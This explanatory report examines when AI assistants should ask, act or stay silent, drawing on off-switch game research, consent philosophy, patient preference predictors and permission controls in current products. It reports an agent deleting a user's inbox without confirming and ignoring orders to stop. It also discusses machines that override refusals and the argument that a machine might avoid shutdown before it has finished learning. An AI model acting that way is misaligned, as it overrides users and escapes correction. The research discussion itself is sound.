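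In a test with simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, users could correct an answer after receiving it, and REVOIR often determined that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models were poor at judging whether asking first would help, and they generally asked fewer questions the more reasoning they did. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results show that REVOIR chose useful questions but don't show whether real people would have found them worth answering.

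*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four. Its main practical advantage is that nobody has to retune a confidence threshold for each new task.

### The tenth interruption

An assistant that judges each interruption separately can interrupt far too often. Ten suggestions in a morning might each seem slightly better than silence, yet the traveller would rather have had none. Tang and colleagues propose a limit on interruptions over a longer period. The assistant can apply a penalty to each interruption and raise it until it stays within the limit.

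In the trip example, a penalty of 2 on every suggestion and question would keep the assistant silent up to a probability of 0.5, and it would never make suggestions. But if the penalty doesn't apply to booking without asking, the threshold for doing so falls from 0.925 to 0.875. A designer who tells an assistant to bother people less may therefore get one that does more without telling them, unless the penalty also applies to unrequested actions.

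*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that had an interruption budget with one that judged questions one at a time. The one-at-a-time agent asked whenever it expected its best question to raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than a fixed amount, and 82% of its best questions met that threshold. For the same expected burden on the user, a budgeted agent earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points. When both approaches had the same budget, they asked about equally often, but the one-at-a-time method still earned 4.5 points less, so it was also choosing worse questions. That method scored questions by how much they would clarify what the user meant, not by how much they would improve the result, so its lower reward isn't strong evidence against calculating the value of information.

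### When the probability is wrong

All these thresholds require calibrated probabilities. When the assistant reports 0.95, the person should want the action 95% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the assistant will book without asking, and its bookings will be worth nothing on average, while asking would have been worth 5.

Calibration is hardest to check when a mistake would do the most harm. If an unwanted booking would do 400 of harm, the assistant may skip the question only if fewer than one booking in 133 would be unwanted. Being 95% sure of that would take about 400 bookings in a row without a mistake. Few travellers will ever make that many, so the evidence would have to come from other people, who may be easier to predict. It therefore seems safer to require a question before any expensive action that can't be undone, whatever the system's probability estimate.

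### Why the probability of a need is not enough

Tang and colleagues combine these considerations in what they call the intervention advantage:

Δ(b, κ) = max Q(b, κ, a) − Q(b, κ, silent)

Here b is the system's estimate of the situation, including what the person wants, how busy they are and how the task is going. κ (kappa) is the ledger of permissions. Q(b, κ, a) is the expected value of taking action a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, after subtracting for interruption, error and lost privacy. The maximum covers every response other than silence that the ledger permits, except those with too high a risk of severe harm. If Δ is zero or less, the system stays silent. Otherwise it takes whichever of these responses has the highest Q.

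Whether the assistant should book a room also depends on how likely it is to pick an acceptable one. Suppose the probability that the traveller needs a room is 0.9, but the assistant has a 36% chance of picking an acceptable one, the rate at which GPT-5.1's suggestions matched what people wanted in the phone-record study. The probability that the traveller wants the assistant's booking is then 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.32, and booking would lose about 24 on average.

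A fixed probability of need works as the threshold for stepping in only if the advantage of stepping in rises steadily with that probability and everything else stays the same. This may be roughly true of a program like LookOut, which offers one service in one setting, but it is much less likely to be true of an assistant that can do hundreds of things.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

An assistance game describes a machine that is uncertain about a person's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives the machine a reason to learn about the person's goal and the person a reason to teach the machine.

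In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Someone who very slightly prefers staples would make two staples if they were alone. But a robot that saw this would probably make 90 staples, when the person would rather have 50 of each. The person does better to make one of each, which shows the robot that they care about both. People who know that an assistant is learning from them may therefore choose differently, and it would be a mistake to interpret their choices as if they were acting alone.

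In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, later illustrated the game with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025) works through that example in detail in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*.

Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, Alice will accept with probability 0.6, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. The extra 8 is the harm her refusals prevent, since there is a 40% chance that the booking would leave her worse off, by 20 on average.

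Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for them, deferring to them is never worse than acting. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, though the benefit shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. For example, if the machine thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to have any value from −10 to 90, booking has an expected value of 40 and deferring 40.5.

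The proof assumes that asking is no burden, but Rob has to weigh the burden of a question against the expected harm of not asking. If a question carries a burden of 3, as in the trip example, an extra 0.5 doesn't justify it, and Rob should book without asking.

### When the reason disappears

A machine that cannot represent doubt about what a person wants calculates no benefit from deferring to them, even when it is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. Machines that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did.

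The benefit of deferring also depends on how well the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But even an adult's occasional errors can remove the reason to defer. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is occasionally misleading, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. When Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, an error rate of just 1.2% is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

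Rob might ask Alice and then ignore her answer. If 2% of her answers are misleading and she says no, the probability that she wants the hotel falls to about 16%. Booking a wanted room gains 45 on average and booking an unwanted one loses only 5, so booking still has a positive expected value. A system that makes every decision by calculating expected value can therefore treat a refusal as weak evidence and act anyway. In the trip example, the assistant books only after a yes. It would be better to make that a fixed rule than to let the system work out each time whether to respect the answer.

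Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, since Alice would then probably want the room. But Neth points out that this loses the advantage the off-switch game seemed to offer, which was that designers wouldn't need to specify a person's goals correctly because the machine would defer. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, and that may be just as hard.

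A machine can also be overconfident because its model of the person leaves something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated robots that received orders from an imperfect person and tried to work out the preferences behind them. With a correct model, a robot that sometimes disobeyed did better than one that always obeyed. When the model lacked features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage and made the robot more obedient.

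Suppose an assistant compares hotels only by price and distance, and assumes that people want both to be low. A traveller asks for a hotel that is more expensive and further away because it has step-free access. No preference in the assistant's model could explain this, so it will treat the request as a mistake. More data about prices and distances won't help. Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest a check. The robot obeys for a trial period and records how often its own inference would have led it to follow a person's first order. If its inference would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

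A machine may have less reason to defer to a person as it learns their preferences, even if its model of them is accurate. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises this as a general objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty to make it defer. Once the machine has learned all it can, it will pursue its best estimate of the goal much as if its designers had fixed that goal from the start. A machine that expects to reach that point may also have a reason to avoid being switched off before then. An ordinary assistant that has read someone's mail for ten years may rarely find a question worth asking, even on matters where the mail has misled it.

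Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it defer more readily but also makes it less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, giving the person more information can sometimes make the machine defer less.

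### Where do the numbers come from?

Nobody knows the right values for this calculation, such as 40 for an unwanted booking and 2 for an unwanted suggestion. Experiments can measure some of the harm of interrupting, but the calculation also has to put money, attention, embarrassment and lost privacy on a single scale. An's survey, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, finds that recent work on proactive agents accounts for this harm only partly, for example through a penalty for false alarms or a measure of mental effort. Researchers in mobile health can learn when to send a prompt by randomising the timing and checking a validated short-term outcome. The survey finds no equivalent for general assistants, so there is no agreed outcome against which to test the values they use.

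Horvitz replies that any threshold implies a judgment about how good or bad the outcomes are relative to each other, even if nobody has written it down. If a designer has an assistant make a booking when the probability that the user wants it is at least 0.9, and otherwise do nothing, the designer is treating an unwanted booking as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Users can make this judgment instead of the designer. LookOut let them enter their own values for the outcomes or set the probabilities at which it would ask and act.

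Rough numbers are also often enough. If an unwanted booking does somewhere between 40 and 400 of harm, an assistant that is 80% sure the person wants it should ask, whichever figure is right. The exact figure matters only when the assistant is between 92.5% and 99.25% sure, and asking is the safer choice in that range. Errors in estimating the burden of a question matter more, because raising it from 3 to 4 was enough to rule out asking altogether. A designer who is unsure of that estimate should probably not let the assistant stop asking because of it.

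These replies are convincing about costs that are hard to measure, but less so about costs that can't be compared at all. A traveller may have no settled view of how much privacy a cheaper room is worth, and writing down an exchange rate won't give them one. Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to such cases by scoring each option on several scales. On one version of their rule, an option counts as better only if it does at least as well on every scale and better on at least one. Often no option does, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. They expect a machine in this position to defer more often, because several values are harder to learn than one. The machine would then ask more questions, but asking is reasonable when the answer depends on a trade-off that only the traveller can make.

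## Why predicting consent is not the same as having it

The calculations so far assumed that the traveller had allowed the assistant to make bookings. Suppose instead that they have never let it spend money, but it is 99% sure they would say yes to this room. Asking then looks like a formality that takes up the traveller's time.

The main argument for asking anyway is that when the traveller says yes, they give the assistant permission to act as well as revealing what they want. Predicting that they would say yes does not give the assistant that permission, however accurate the prediction is.

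### What a yes does

Someone who drives off in a neighbour's car without asking has not borrowed it, even if the neighbour would have agreed. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the usual explanation that consent is a power and works only when its holder exercises it. Owners can permit others to use their property only by actually agreeing, so the fact that they would have agreed does not give permission.

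The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes express consent, such as typing "book it", from tacit consent, which a person can give by acting in a certain way or even by staying silent. Silence counts as consent only if it amounts to a choice, in a situation where the choice is clear and nobody is applying pressure. Suppose an AI assistant writes to a traveller, "I'll book this room at six unless you object." A traveller who reads the message and lets six o'clock pass has plausibly consented, but one who was asleep has not, because they made no choice.

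Presumed consent means treating people as if they had agreed unless they object. Austria presumes that people agree to donate their organs, while Germany requires them to sign up, which is largely why a far larger share of Austrians than Germans count as donors. Such a policy is easier to defend when people know about it and can easily opt out. If a default is buried in an assistant's settings, people may not know about it or may find it hard to change.

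The assistant's 99% is an estimate of hypothetical consent, which is what a person would agree to under conditions that don't hold. More data can improve the estimate of what the traveller would have agreed to, but it doesn't mean the traveller has agreed.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent has to be communicated. Some think a person can consent just by deciding to waive their objection. On that view, the traveller might already have consented without telling anyone, and the assistant might correctly guess that they had. But a traveller who has not thought about hotels has made no such decision, so the assistant can only predict what they would decide.

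### The case for acting on the forecast

Taken strictly, this argument would rule out things almost everyone accepts. Doctors give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who will die without it. A bystander grabs a stranger who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and doesn't understand the warning. A passenger gently touches a sleeping neighbour's arm when the train reaches its last stop. Long-term partners do many things for and to each other that would need an explicit yes from anyone else. In each case, it seems natural to say the person would have agreed.

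One reply is that the person's reasons for consenting justify these actions, rather than the forecast that they would consent. The patient would consent to the transfusion because they want to live, and that is already a reason to give it. If so, the forecast adds no further reason. Similarly, the traveller would agree to the hotel room because it is convenient and fairly priced. The assistant has already counted those benefits in the room's expected value, so it counts them twice if it also treats the forecast as permission.

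Enoch doesn't think this reply covers every case, and asks us to imagine two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. The other is afraid of needles and regards the fear as something to overcome. Surviving would be equally good for both, but Enoch judges that doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, while treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. What each patient would have said must therefore matter somehow. Enoch explains that the religious refusal expresses a commitment the patient endorses and the fear does not, which is close to the distinction between endorsed and merely revealed preferences.

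Enoch concludes from this that consent protects both a person's ability to live by their own deep commitments and their sovereignty, meaning that some decisions are theirs to make whether or not a deep commitment is at stake. In Enoch's example, a daughter worried about her father's health refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on the salt, but it is his dinner, so he should have the final say. A good prediction of what someone would agree to can help others respect that person's commitments, but it can't give the person the final say, because they have to make the decision themselves.

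This explains why the transfusion is a poor model for the hotel booking. An unconscious patient cannot make the final decision, so others can respect only the patient's commitments and survival. The traveller can decide, and although their choice of room probably has little to do with their deep commitments, their money, correspondence and name are theirs to control. Enoch also mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent someone's borrowing it without asking. Taking the book is a mistake even though the prediction that the colleague would say yes is correct.

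Forecasts seem more useful as a reason to hold back. An assistant can't treat a predicted yes as permission, but expecting the person to object can be enough reason to stop an action they have authorised. If the traveller has allowed the assistant to book hotels for work trips, but the assistant expects them to object to a chain they have boycotted for years, it should ask or choose another hotel.

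### Choosing not to choose

The most practical argument for acting on forecasts is that constant questions are a burden. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that people often want someone else to decide for them because they lack attention or information, or distrust their own judgment. Many would rather leave decisions about their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and may be willing to pay for it. Forcing them to choose overrides their wishes, so Sunstein regards it as a kind of paternalism. Whether people should have to choose depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm mistakes would do.

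Sunstein also considered "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data about a person's past choices to select purchases for them. When Sunstein examined how people reacted to the idea, most rejected it and preferred to choose for themselves. That is a good reason to let people sign up for such a service rather than enrol everyone. Automatic enrolment would impose the service on a majority who don't want it, while voluntary enrolment would let the minority have it with some effort. Sunstein adds that people learn and develop their preferences by choosing, so even someone who could delegate every purchase might have a reason not to.

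Someone who signs up for predictive shopping has consented to it, because choosing not to choose is a choice. But Sunstein also considers people who would delegate a decision if asked, and they have not yet delegated anything. The assistant can't obtain the traveller's consent by predicting that the traveller would be happy to stop answering questions.

An assistant can instead ask for broader permission. In the trip example, each question carried a burden of 3. Asking separately about 20 hotel bookings a year would impose a total burden of 60, while asking once for permission to make such bookings would impose only 3. The broader question needs more thought, and the traveller may not foresee everything their answer will cover, so the permission should have limits. But most of the burden comes from asking about each action separately, so an assistant can reduce it without treating a forecast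 as consent.

### A limit or a price

A designer could try to respect permission by subtracting a penalty from the value of any unauthorised action. Tang and colleagues reject this, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the penalty. Their system instead removes unauthorised actions from the list before it compares values. An action stays on the list only if it passes two tests:

a ∈ A_perm(κ) and Pr[L(a) > H] ≤ ε

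The first test is that action a must belong to A_perm(κ), the set of actions that the ledger of permissions κ allows. The second is that the probability of severe harm, meaning a loss L(a) above the acceptable limit H, must not exceed ε. Suppose H is €1,000 and ε is 1%. An assistant with permission to book hotels still couldn't prepay €2,000 for a non-refundable stay if there were a 2% chance that the traveller would have to cancel.

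To see how a penalty and a limit differ, suppose the traveller is on a long flight and has never authorised any bookings. The last suitable room will be gone before they land, so the assistant can't ask them in time. It is 98% sure they want the room. An unwanted booking would cause 40 units of harm, as before, and the designer has set a penalty of 20 for acting without permission.

If the room is worth 10 to a traveller who wants it, booking has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 − 20, or −11, and the assistant stays silent. If a trade fair has filled the rest of the city and the room is worth 30, the expected value is 8.6, and the assistant books. It will book without permission whenever it values the room at more than about 21. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, the assistant doesn't book at any value, because booking is not on the list.

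A designer could raise the penalty until no hotel room would outweigh it, and the two systems would then behave alike. But with any finite penalty, the assistant still decides whether to act without permission by estimating whether the benefit outweighs the penalty. If it overestimates how much people value its help, it will override them most often where its estimate is furthest off.

The limit also means the traveller loses the chance to have the room worth 30 booked, which would have had an expected value of 28.6 without the penalty. They could have avoided this by telling the assistant before take-off that it may book refundable rooms for work trips, up to €200 a night, until the end of the year. The booking would then be on the list, and the assistant could compare its value with those of the other responses as usual.

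Tang and colleagues still allow the system to estimate how willing a person is to give permission. Like its other guesses about what the person wants, this estimate can help it decide whether to ask, but can't change the ledger of permissions the person has given. If the system is unsure whether it has permission, it may ask for authorisation but can't act outside the conversation. They also suggest separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. In their model, only missing permission and too high a risk of severe harm rule out an action absolutely. The system can weigh interruptions, questions and lost privacy against benefits, within a set limit.

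The limit depends on how the assistant interprets what the person permitted. "Sort out Lisbon" might authorise a booking or only some research, and permission for work trips might or might not cover the weekend after a conference. If the assistant settles such questions by predicting what the traveller would have agreed to, it is again relying on a prediction in place of permission. When the answer decides whether it may spend money, it should ask what the permission covers and record the reply.

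### When nobody can ask

Medicine has the most developed debate about predicted consent, because doctors must sometimes decide for people who cannot answer. Most people never write an advance directive stating what treatment they would want, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that existing directives often don't fit the situation that arises. In many countries, a relative or other surrogate must then work out what the patient would have decided in that situation and choose it, a standard called substituted judgment.

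*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates made mistakes in about a third of cases. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then estimate what a particular patient would want from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of a group and ignore their own values. The objection has some force even if the model predicts as accurately as a relative does, because its mistakes would fall mainly on people whose values are unusual for their group,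 such as a Christian Scientist with otherwise ordinary characteristics.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a language model trained further on text by or about the individual patient. Nobody has yet fully tested this design, but simpler predictors have had some success. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It compared three models, one trained on demographic data, one on information likely to be in medical records and one on richer data about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

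Language models have reached similar figures with simulated patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 artificial patients. Given 28 of each patient's treatment choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70% accuracy. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), by the same researchers, tested GPT-4 on 605 artificial patients choosing between kidney transplants. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% when given one earlier choice to 80% when given five. Newer models might do better. But a statistical model produced these patients' choices, so they were probably more regular than those of seriously ill people.

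Even a test on real people can't fully show whether a predictor works. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that an incapacitated patient can't confirm the prediction and may die because of it. A patient who recovers may have changed their mind, or been changed by the illness. Researchers therefore have to ask people who still have capacity what they would want in imagined situations. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people about to lose capacity. They argue that the fair comparison is between the predictor and relatives, whose guesses are just as hard to check.

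Some critics think a predictor has to understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that if a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even without knowing why. A language model could also point relatives to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said they would never want to live unable to communicate. This seems right, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma, as its title indicates. If the patient left an email like that, relatives could read it themselves, and if they left nothing relevant, the model would have to fall back on what people in general want. The model would be most useful when the evidence is scattered across thousands of messages that nobody has time to read. No test has shown how common such cases are.

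Using the predictor requires separate permission because it reads private messages. Earp and colleagues would prefer people to give this permission while they still can, and to say which kinds of data the predictor may use. If a patient never gave permission, they suggest asking a surrogate to consent or using only public posts. But people often choose which parts of their lives to show in public posts, and a surrogate has to guess whether the patient would have wanted a machine to predict their preferences.

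Two more recent proposals would use the prediction while the patient can still correct it. In one, which Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style, the model drafts an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. A person who approves the draft has made a decision, so doctors don't have to rely on a prediction alone. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the other, a "patient co-pilot" in development at the National University of Singapore that learns what matters to a patient by taking them through a series of scenarios.

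The case for predicting what unconscious patients would want gives little support to an assistant that books hotels without permission. Someone has to decide for the patient, because withholding treatment may be as irreversible as giving it. The doctors and relatives also have authority to decide, which doesn't come from their skill at predicting. A neighbour who could predict the patient's wishes better than the family would not gain the right to choose the treatment. Earp and colleagues intend their predictor to inform the people who already have that right, generally alongside other evidence.

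### When acting without consent is easier to defend

Acting without consent can still be more defensible in the accepted cases, partly because nobody can ask in time. A sleeping passenger can't answer until someone wakes them, and the patient will die before they can speak. But an assistant can wait for a traveller to finish a two-hour meeting if the room will still be available afterwards. It should count someone as unreachable only if waiting for an answer would do real harm.

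Low stakes also make it easier to justify acting without express consent, which is why touching a stranger's arm on the train seems harmless. But an assistant's small actions can add up. If it makes 50 unauthorised purchases of €5 each, it spends €250 of someone else's money.

A mistake does less harm if the person can undo it. In Tang and colleagues' model, this lowers the expected harm of acting but doesn't add to the list of permitted actions. The person has to know about the action in time to undo it, so an assistant that makes a refundable booking without telling the traveller gives them little protection. Some effects remain even after a full refund, since the hotel will still have the traveller's name and dates.

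Prior general agreement is the strongest of these features because it is actual consent, though to a range of actions and not to each one. Long relationships partly work this way, because partners have had years to object to what the other does and each knows roughly what the other accepts. An assistant may have equally long records, but they are a weaker basis for acting if the person never had an occasion to say what it could do without asking. Agreement also goes out of date. Someone who said "handle my travel" in the spring may not expect it to cover a trip to a family funeral in the autumn.

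Acting without consent is harder to defend when it affects other people, and the user's permission may not be enough to fix this. If the assistant messages the traveller's sister to ask for her spare room, it reveals the traveller's plans and leaves the sister having to agree or refuse. The traveller can authorise the message, but can't agree to host a guest on the sister's behalf.

Suppose the assistant books a refundable room while the traveller is in the air, tells them as soon as they land and makes it easy to cancel. This is still overreach, because it had no permission. But Enoch notes that consent can affect how wrong an action is as well as whether it is wrong, and the refund, prompt notice and easy cancellation also seem to make this booking less wrong. Most people would mind it much less than a non-refundable one they discovered on a bank statement. A designer could instead have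 the assistant ask during set-up whether it may reserve refundable rooms when it can't reach the traveller.

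## Permission rules and controls in current assistants

A company can train a model to interpret unstated wishes sensibly, and it can also build controls that still work when the model misinterprets those wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on how their models should interpret unstated wishes, and OpenAI's newest assistant is an example of a product with such controls.

### What developers tell their models

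OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

OpenAI's Model Spec now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value, which leaves room for other evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people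 intend and prefer. Faithfulness also includes a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A model can therefore use a guess about the user's wishes to interpret an instruction, but not to override a boundary set by OpenAI or the developer.

In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants help with the flow of an essay, for example, probably doesn't want the argument rewritten. Claude should also meet standards that people rarely think to state, such as keeping to the programming language a project already uses. It may voice a concern about how someone wants a thing done but should then accept their choice, because people have a right to make decisions about their own lives.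 If Claude is asked to fix one bug and notices others, Anthropic wants it to point them out but not necessarily fix them.

Suppose the traveller asks an assistant to move the Lisbon flight a day earlier but doesn't mention the hotel, which is still booked from the original date. The traveller now has nowhere to sleep on the first night. On OpenAI's approach, the hotel booking is context that suggests the traveller wants an extra night, and the value of human agency favours letting them decide. The extra night also resembles Anthropic's second bug. Both companies would probably want the assistant to change the flight, mention the missing night and leave the hotel booking unchanged until the traveller replies. They differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI gives more prominence to whose instructions apply, while Anthropic lists several things for Claude to consider and relies on its judgment to balance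 them.

This case is easy because every consideration supports the same answer. It would be harder if the hotel had one room left for the extra night and the traveller was already in the air. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who compared the new Spec with the old one, argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of OpenAI's added examples are too easy in the same way, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

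A model may not follow even clear instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when told to. A control outside the model can block such deletions even when the model ignores its instructions.

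### How a dot gets from a price drop to a refund

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent with its own computer that keeps working between conversations, using the apps its user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among a dot's tasks, so a dot could easily come across a conference trip with no hotel booked.

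An OpenAI dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks when nobody is talking to it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, describes this background work as read-only, meaning the dot can look things up but not change them.

A proposal usually starts with something the dot notices during this work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the examples of an unexpected increase in an internet bill and a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event. In another example, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. Without being asked, it checks whether the shop matches lower prices, and it starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot can fairly safely predict that the user would want the $300 back, but it still needs approval before it contacts the shop on the user's behalf.

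Anthropic's sample conversation for Duet requires approval at a different point. The agent got the café owner's approval before paying the fee but not before contacting the county. A dot that treated the county as it treats the television shop would have asked the owner before contacting the county.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that people give dots goals and define what dots can do on their own, using Custom Rules to set these preferences. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists access and permissions separately from the review and approval of actions. Someone might connect a mail account, for example, but not want the dot to send mail from it. ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps also cover both reading from an account and acting in it. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, these settings can't grant access that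 the app's provider withholds or override an employer's policy.

Some users will also rely on written instructions. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends giving the assistant a few before starting, and distinguishes letting an AI find a better internet deal from letting it sign the user up with a new provider. That distinction is sensible, but an instruction typed into a chat may not be enforced like a setting.

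OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act. It has explained how such a check works in Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. When it requests to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent grades the request, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. This reviewer can catch a mistake the first agent made while focused on its task. But it also has to estimate the user's intent, and two agents built on similar models may get that intent wrong in the same way. Because the reviewer's approval is also a prediction, it counts as the user's permission only if the user chose to delegate such decisions to the reviewer.

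### Eighteen actions in one day

Rules set in advance could keep an agent within its permission without constant questions. Yan tested them on 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting out an inbox, getting to the airport and finalizing travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond those goals.

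Yan calls these seven actions overreach even if the participant approves them, but this report has so far not counted approved actions as overreach. Yan's results therefore show how often people held the agent to its original task, which isn't quite the same as how often it acted without permission.

One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another 44, an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

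The people with rules blocked about 40% of the seven extra actions, compared with 54% in the group with the screening model and 60% among those who decided everything themselves. After adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided everything (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

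Most of the extra actions in the rules group went ahead because people said yes when the assistant asked. The 35 participants faced 245 such actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 came back to them as questions, and they approved 133. This table shows how often people said yes when asked:

| Action beyond the task | Decided everything | Model screened first | Set rules first |
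|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already settled the matter. Those who chose "never" would probably have refused, so leaving them out could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. If we count every "never" as a refusal and every "do it automatically" as an approval, people in the rules group still let 60% of the extra actions through, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything.

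Yan couldn't determine why the rules group said yes more often. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, or they may have taken a question as a sign that the action had passed some test. People who judged all 18 actions may also have got into the habit of comparing each one with the task.

Yan's groups were also not fully random, because Yan recruited more participants for the rules group alone after assigning people at random. The gap was slightly larger among the 94 people assigned at random, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. A more serious limitation is that the money, bank account and messages were imaginary. It is easy to approve a $12 policy that you won't have to pay for, so the approval rates may be too high in every group.

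### Rules that settle nothing

The participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules and decided in advance for only the other 26. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for all four categories. Yan concludes that people may prefer to judge case by case and may be unwilling or unable to turn that preference into a firm rule.

This was often reasonable. Someone who chose "never" for spending would have lost the ride to the airport, and someone who chose "do it automatically" would have paid for insurance they hadn't asked for. A rule allowing only airport rides under $40 would have avoided both problems, but the interface didn't offer one. Broad categories explain the choices about private information less well. Both actions in that category went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything required. Only 10 people chose it, while 23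 chose to be asked, though none of them knew beforehand what the actions would be.

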